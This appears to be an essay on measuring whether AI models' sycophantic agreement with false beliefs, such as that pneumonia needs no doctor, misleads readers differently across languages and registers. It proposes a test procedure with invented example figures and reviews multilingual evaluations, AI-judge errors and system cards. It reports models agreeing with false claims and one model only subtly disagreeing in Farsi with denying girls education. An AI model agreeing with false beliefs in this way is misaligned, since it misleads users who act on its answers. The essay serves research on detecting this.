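Suppose researchers write one false agreement about pneumonia in plain and formal versions, in English and in Arabic, and show these versions to people who lean towards the false belief but aren't sure of it. The plain Arabic version would be in Egyptian dialect and the formal one in Standard Arabic. The table shows what each view would predict, if it alone were true, for *r*, the share of people who act on the agreement.

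| View | Formal compared with plain, in English | Formal compared with plain, in Arabic | Arabic compared with English, both plain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prestige of the variety | Slightly higher | Much higher | Same or lower |
| Hard technical words | Higher | Little change | Same |
| Certainty words | Same, if the markers stay the same | Same, if the markers stay the same | Depends on how readers take the markers |
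| The model's behaviour | Same | Same | Same |
| The speakers | Same | Same | Higher where people trust AI more |

The row for the model's behaviour shows no change because the researchers have fixed the answer. The row for hard words is based on the assumption that difficulty impresses people. If difficulty makes them defer to a real doctor instead, as the experiments on easy science articles suggest, the English entry should be "lower". If authority doesn't affect agreement, formal wording should make no difference in either language.

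Suppose, for example, that 30% of English readers act on the plain version and 34% on the formal one. Arabic figures of 30% and 42% would make prestige the likelier explanation, while 30% and 31% would make hard words likelier. Figures of 40% and 44% would suggest that formal wording has the same effect in both languages and that Arabic speakers rely on chatbots more.

Only the first column has data on agreement, from Sun and Wang and from Cheng and colleagues. Neither experiment used a false factual claim or recorded whether people acted on one. The nearest evidence for the second column is the Lebanese study, in which robots recommended places to people who had no opinion of those places. The nearest evidence for the third comes from the bilingual experiments on certainty words, but they left out Arabic and did not involve agreement with the user.

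All the experiments on sycophancy whose participants' location is known took place in English-speaking countries. Researchers could run them in other languages too. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues ran a chatbot study with 1,100 people in ten countries and nine languages, including Arabic, Japanese and German. It tested how people respond to a humanlike style, and nobody has yet published a version in which the chatbot agrees with something false.

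## How to check honesty language by language

To find out whether a model's false agreement does more harm in Arabic than in English, a developer needs to know how often the model agrees with false beliefs in each language and how often readers act on those agreements. Researchers have published ways to measure both, but they used unrelated questions for the two measurements. A better test would record when the model agrees with a false belief, then measure how often readers act on those same answers.

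### A procedure in four steps

The first step is to test the model. Native speakers collect false beliefs held in their community, such as that pneumonia is just a heavy cold. Some beliefs should be the same in every language, so that results are comparable, and others should be local, because a misconception common in Berlin may be unknown in Cairo. For each belief, the testers ask the model a neutral question, such as whether pneumonia needs treatment, to see whether it knows the answer in that language. They also send a message from a simulated user who states the belief as fact, to see whether the model goes along with it. Some simulated users should hold true beliefs, since otherwise a model that contradicted everyone would get a perfect score.

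Next, native speakers rewrite each of the model's false agreements in a plain version and a formal one. In Egypt, the plain version would be in Egyptian Arabic and the formal one in Standard Arabic. The writers list the claims in the original and keep all of them in both versions, with the same degree of certainty and at roughly the same length. Other native speakers, who haven't seen the list, then write down what each version claims. If their lists for the two versions differ, the content isn't equal and the writers revise it.

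The third step needs readers who lean towards the false belief. Each one is randomly shown the plain version, the formal version or no answer, then decides whether to act on the belief or check it first, for example by opening a page from a health service. Checking should involve some inconvenience, such as a minute's wait, because it usually does in real life and because almost everyone would check if it were effortless. A delay is easier to keep equal across countries than a payment. All participants need the correct information before they leave, since many of them will have read that pneumonia doesn't need a doctor.

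The last step combines the results. As before, *s* is the share of false beliefs that the model agrees with, and *r* is the share of readers who act on a false agreement. Let *r*₀ be the share who act on the belief without seeing any answer. Then

extra risk = *s* × (*r* − *r*₀).

This estimates how many users, out of all those with a false belief, act on it because the model agreed.

| Step | Published work | Still a proposal |
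|---|---|---|
| Test the model | Pokharel and Agrawal tested knowledge and yielding separately in six languages, with multiple-choice questions | Combining local misconceptions, free-text replies and users with true beliefs |
| Write two versions | Experiments on wording within one language, some with text from a model or a thesaurus | Plain and formal false agreements by native speakers of several languages |
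| Measure reliance | Rathi and colleagues had bilinguals choose between relying on an unseen answer and looking it up | The same choice with the answer visible, for people who already lean towards a false belief |
| Combine the results | The overreliance risk of Rathi and colleagues, based on exam errors and trivia choices | A risk based on the same false agreements throughout, with a comparison group |

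### A worked example

Suppose that a developer runs this test in two languages, A and B, and gets these results. All the numbers are invented.

| Invented result | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| False beliefs the model agrees with (*s*) | 20% | 12% |
| Agreements that the model words formally | 30% | 80% |
| Readers who act after a plain agreement | 35% | 45% |
| Readers who act after a formal agreement | 40% | 70% |
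| Readers who act without any answer (*r*₀) | 25% | 25% |
| Average reliance for the model's mix of wordings (*r*) | 36.5% | 65% |
| Extra users misled, per 100 with a false belief | 2.3 | 4.8 |

The model is less sycophantic in B but misleads about twice as many people there, so a developer who looked only at sycophancy rates would work on the wrong language. When the model agrees with users in B, it usually does so in formal language, which makes readers of B much more likely to rely on the answer. Their average reliance is 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.65, so the extra risk is 0.12 × (0.65 − 0.25) = 0.048, or 4.8 users in 100.

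The results also suggest what to change. In B, always using plain wording would lower the extra risk to 2.4 in 100, as would halving the number of false beliefs the model agrees with. In A, plain wording would lower the risk only from 2.3 to 2.0, while halving the false agreements would lower it to about 1.2. The developer can then use the neutral questions to decide whether to work on the model's knowledge or its firmness.

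These estimates would have wide margins of error. With 1,000 independent prompts per language, 356 readers who saw the model's mix of wordings and 356 who saw no answer, the 95% ranges would be about 0.9 to 3.7 for A and 3.7 to 5.9 for B, so the test would be just large enough to distinguish the two languages.

### How many readers it takes

Suppose that formal wording raises reliance from 60% to 70%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, each version needs

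*n* = [1.96 × √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

independent judgments, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two reliance rates and *p̄* is their average. This comes to about 356 per version, or 712 in all.

Testing whether formal wording matters more in one language than in another takes far more people than testing whether it matters within one language. The comparison is a difference between two differences, so it includes the chance errors of four groups instead of two. To detect a gap of 10 percentage points, each group needs roughly 710 judgments, about twice as many, for a total of about 2,850. An experiment large enough to find an effect in English can therefore easily miss an equally large difference between English and Arabic.

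Halving the size of an effect roughly quadruples the sample needed to detect it. The rough estimate was that reliance rises from 30% with African American English to 33.6% with standard English. Detecting a rise that small would take about 2,600 judgments per version for just one language.

The formula assumes independent judgments, but one person's judgments are correlated, because someone who is cautious about one answer tends to be cautious about the next. If each person judges *m* answers and the correlation between their judgments is *ρ*, the required number grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. With ten answers each and an assumed correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2.8, so a study that would need 356 independent judgments needs about 1,000 judgments from 100 people. In the bilingual experiment by Rathi and colleagues, 45 people per language pair each saw five strengtheners in each language,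 which gives only 225 judgments per language. The experiment was more sensitive than one of the same size with different people in each language, because each person's general level of caution largely cancelled out when their answers in the two languages were compared.

Researchers also need to cover many different false beliefs. They can learn what people do about pneumonia by showing a thousand readers the same answer about it, but formal wording may have a different effect on an answer about leftover rice.

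### When translation changes the test

In 2025, Singapore's AI safety institute led a joint multilingual testing exercise with government bodies from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The group tested two openly available models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). The prompts concerned privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules. The exercise didn't test sycophancy, but a sycophancy test would face the same problems.

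Some translations changed what the user was asking for. One English prompt was a request to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used *menyalin* ("copy"), which sounds much more innocent. If a translation softened a false belief in the same way, the model might agree in Malay because the claim was milder.

The translators wrote the Farsi prompts in formal language, but native speakers may well chat with a model in informal Farsi, which is substantially different. Since some models give in more to users who write in a sophisticated style, a formal test could overstate how often the model agrees with ordinary users. Testers should write both the user's message and the answer in each register.

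The models often didn't reply in the language of the prompt. One answered half of the Cantonese prompts entirely in English and another 42% entirely in Mandarin. One of the models replied in English to more than three quarters of the Telugu prompts. The Telugu column in a table of sycophancy rates could therefore mostly describe English text. Testers need to record the language and variety of every reply, and decide in advance what to do with replies in the wrong one. Dropping them would make the results tidier but would leave out replies that real users receive.

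Even a good translation can't make the setting the same. The Cantonese prompts were in the Hong Kong variety, but the reviewer judged the replies by Canadian law, under which some of the works in the copyright questions were no longer protected. Medical questions raise a similar problem, because "see a doctor" is different advice where the nearest doctor is two hours away.

### Ratings that don't mean the same thing

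As in the trust surveys, the same score may mean different things to different groups, which is a problem with asking readers how convincing an answer is, though asking would be cheaper than watching what they do. Agreement among readers of one language doesn't solve this. Three Japanese raters could all give a phrase a 5 while three Americans gave its exact equivalent a 6, even if both groups found it equally convincing.

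Rathi and colleagues used Fleiss' kappa to measure how well their three raters in each language agreed about certainty. Kappa is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement, and it ranged from 0.26 in Mandarin to 0.45 in English. They took this as evidence that the ratings were comparable across languages, but kappa measures only agreement within each language. The Mandarin figure may also be low only because raters agreed most easily about hedges, and there were hardly any in Mandarin.

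Before the main task, the researchers had fifteen candidates per language rate fifteen phrases, and kept the six whose ratings came closest to their own. This makes ratings easier to compare across languages, but it may also have excluded people who read the phrases in a normal local way that the researchers didn't expect.

A better check would have bilingual people rate the same reference answers in both languages. Researchers could also ask for a percentage chance that the answer is right, which is less vague than a score out of seven. They could avoid rating scales by observing whether people act on an answer or check it first, although people who have learned that checking is usually a waste of time will still behave differently from those who haven't.

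### AI judges of uneven quality

Thousands of free-text replies are too many for people to read, so researchers often have another model judge them. In the joint exercise, the AI judge disagreed with human reviewers on 18.9% of the Japanese labels, 15.0% of the Telugu ones and 10.6% of the Mandarin ones. Disagreement was above 5% in six of the ten languages.

The direction of the judge's errors matters more than their number. In 400 Japanese replies from one model, the human reviewers found 81 unacceptable, and the judge flagged only 41 of them. In 400 replies from the other model, the humans found 30 unacceptable, and the judge flagged 11 of them. The judge never flagged a reply that the humans had accepted. Its flags put the first model's failure rate at about 10%, while the reviewers put it at 20%. In French, the judge and the humans agreed about acceptability 97% of the time, so a comparison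 based on this judge alone would make Japanese look safer than it was.

The real disagreement in Japanese may have been even larger, because the reviewers could see the judge's verdicts as they worked, which may have influenced them. Human labels aren't a perfect standard either. The four Korean reviewers often disagreed with one another and sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same reply again. Only one person reviewed the Farsi replies.

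The judge's trouble with indirect replies is especially worrying when measuring sycophancy. In Farsi, it missed refusals unless they came at the beginning of the reply. Vij and colleagues report that models avoided blunt refusals in Farsi, French, Japanese and Korean, where these can seem impolite. A judge with this weakness might count a polite correction at the end of a reply as agreement, and so overstate sycophancy in those languages.

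Researchers often skip the checks that would reveal such errors. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveyed 33 papers on multilingual work and found that 23 had compared their LLM judge with people or known answers in at least one language, though sometimes only in English. One team built a judge to rate dialogue in five languages but checked it against human ratings only in English. The survey also cites a study of nine languages in which GPT-4 tended to give higher scores when human raters disagreed, especially in languages with less data or a non-Latin script.

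Researchers can check an AI judge against human labels, as *IndicSafe* (2026) shows for South Asian languages. Eighteen bilingual people labelled 3,000 model outputs, and their labels agreed fairly well with GPT-4o's (an average kappa of 0.63 across languages). But a good average can hide poor agreement in one language, so each language needs its own human-labelled sample. That sample has to include replies that the judge passed, so that researchers can see what it missed. If a judge catches only half of the false agreements in Japanese and raises no false alarms, researchers can double its count to correct for the ones it missed.

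*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports two improvements in the next joint exercise. The testers used two AI judges instead of one, and they translated the judges' instructions into the language of the task to see whether that changed the judges' reasoning. Two judges can still miss the same errors, particularly if both were trained mostly on English.

### System cards and chat logs

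Developers publish some relevant results in system cards, the reports on abilities and safety that come with new models. Anthropic's February 2026 card has one section on factual honesty in several languages and another on false premises. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the company's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, also reports the two results separately. The model answered 12.1% of the questions in a multilingual factual test wrongly and said it was unsure about 55.2%, while its honesty rate on false premises was 80.0%. The summary in Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 gives only a single overall finding on sycophancy, which it describes as markedly improved.

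None of these headline results breaks down sycophancy by language. A company that already has both tests should be able to add this fairly easily by running the false-premise test in the same languages as the factual one.

Chat logs can show how people respond outside an experiment. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed 489,283 answers from English conversations with ChatGPT and other assistants, together with the user's next message. A language model labelled those messages as accepting the answer, checking it (for example, by asking for a source) or challenging it. Where these labels applied, users visibly checked or challenged 28.7% of the answers.

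About 31.9% of those answers appealed to some authority, such as research or experts, but only 1.33% contained a web address. The first figure is probably too high, because the detection method was right only about two thirds of the time in a small check. Even when corrected for this, appeals to authority were about sixteen times as common as web addresses. The saved records may also lack some links that users saw.

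Users checked and challenged answers containing these appeals somewhat more than other answers. This doesn't show that appeals to authority make people suspicious, since models may mention experts mostly when a subject is disputed. When answers expressed uncertainty, the ratio of checking to accepting was only about 10% higher, and the ratio of challenging to accepting was about 4% higher.

Logs don't show what users do outside the conversation, which is a serious limitation for a study of reliance. A user who reads that pneumonia is harmless and then rings a clinic may leave the same record as one who goes back to bed. Biswas and Lin count both as accepting the answer if they carry on with the conversation. The logs also don't show whether an answer was true, so accepting it may have been sensible. The labels are uncertain too. One person reviewed a sample and agreed with 89% of the checking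 labels and 92% of the challenging ones, but nobody measured how many checks and challenges the model had missed.

Comparing logs across languages would have further problems. People questioned answers heavily in 14.0% of the longer conversations about technical help but only 5.2% of those about writing. If Arabic speakers used an assistant more for writing, their logs would show less questioning even if they were no more deferential. The model that sorts the messages might also misclassify a Japanese user's polite doubt as acceptance. Logs are better for noticing changes within a language. If checking in Arabic fell sharply after an update, while people were asking about the same subjects, a developer would have good reason to run an experiment.

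### Equal wording or equal effect

Once these measurements exist, someone has to decide what counts as treating languages equally. One standard is equal wording, where the model gives the same answer with the same strength in every language. A bilingual user who asks in both languages then gets the same answer, and translators can check this without an experiment. The developer also doesn't need a theory of how Germans or Egyptians think.

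A phrase may have no exact equivalent in another language. A literal translation of "I think" can express real doubt in one language and only politeness in another. In the study of climate reports, Chinese readers took the official translation of "likely" to mean about 50%. A developer who knows this and keeps the literal translation is predictably misinforming people.

The other standard is equal effect, under which readers of every language should rely on the model to the same extent. This standard is appealing because harm depends on what people do with an answer, however a translator judges the wording. But equal reliance would be a poor goal when the model is more accurate in some languages than in others, because people should rely more on the more accurate answers. Some people may also have good reasons to rely on a chatbot more, such as having no doctor nearby. Nigerians report more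 trust in AI than Germans do, so the standard, taken literally, would require a model to sound less sure to Nigerians about the same fact, which would be condescending and dishonest.

A more defensible standard is equal understanding. Readers of every language should understand the model's claims in the same way and have an accurate idea of how likely it is to be right. What they do next is up to them. The wording can differ between languages, but only to convey the same message.

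In one case from the joint exercise, a model was asked about denying girls an education. It strongly condemned the idea in English, but in Farsi it said that girls could benefit from education and disagreed only subtly. The reviewers accepted both replies under their guidelines, but noted that the Farsi one could reinforce the user's belief. To check for equal understanding, a tester would ask readers of each reply whether the model had agreed with the user. If 95% of English readers and 60% of Farsi readers correctly said no (invented figures), the Farsi reply would fail, even if its politeness sounded natural in Farsi.

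Users of different languages may understand answers equally well but still rely on them to different degrees, as the conflicting results on confident Japanese phrases suggest. Reliance is therefore also worth measuring, since differences may be a sign that something is wrong, but the aim is not to make it equal.

### Changing the wording

The best remedy for false agreement is for the model to stop agreeing with false claims. Changes in wording are a fallback, and they affect true answers as well as false ones.

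A plain restatement is the simplest change. After saying that a self-limiting infection doesn't warrant pharmacological intervention, the model would add, "In other words, you don't need medicine or a doctor." Some readers would only then notice how much the answer claims. But easy scientific texts seem to make people more confident in their own judgement, so the restatement could also make a false claim more persuasive. Plain words can also be less precise. "It gets better by itself" is a fair substitute for "self-limiting", but "a bug" is a poor one for "a bacterial infection", because antibiotics work on bacteria but not on viruses. Plain restatement is most clearly useful in corrections, where a reader who misses the point may come to harm.

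Locally calibrated hedges would use whichever phrase conveys the right amount of doubt in each language. When it has real doubts, a model answering in Japanese might avoid *to omou* and say outright that it may be wrong and that the user should check. The experiment by Rathi and colleagues gives this approach only indirect support, because they measured responses to existing phrases and didn't test better ones. A hedge also helps only if the model is wrong more often when it hedges, which was barely true of the models they tested.

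Calibrating hedges for a whole language also risks stereotyping its speakers. Japanese readers disagreed about many phrases, so a single rule for them would be wrong for many of them. It would be safer to state the reason for the doubt, such as that the model can't examine the user's chest. A reason is easier to translate than a degree of certainty, and readers can see from it what to check.

Appeals to authority are easier to address. A model could mention doctors or research only when it names a source that the user can open. This would remove some unsupported appeals in every language without assumptions about how its speakers respond to them. It would help some users less than others, though, because someone who asks in Yoruba may get a link to a page in English. Users may also trust a claim because of a link they never open, and the page may not support the claim.

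Answering in the low variety is the riskiest change. Users might follow an explanation in Egyptian Arabic more closely and notice more easily when it lacks substance, as listeners in Lebanon seemed to do with dialect-speaking robots. But a model that imitates a variety badly can insult its speakers, as some speakers of African American English found. Even a fluent answer in dialect, if unrequested, can suggest that the user couldn't manage the standard language. The low variety can also be hard to write. Cantonese, for example, has no standard spelling.

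The model can avoid most of the insult by replying in dialect to people who write in it and letting anyone switch. For medical questions, it could explain the illness in dialect and give the Standard Arabic term in brackets, so the user can search for it or repeat it to a doctor.
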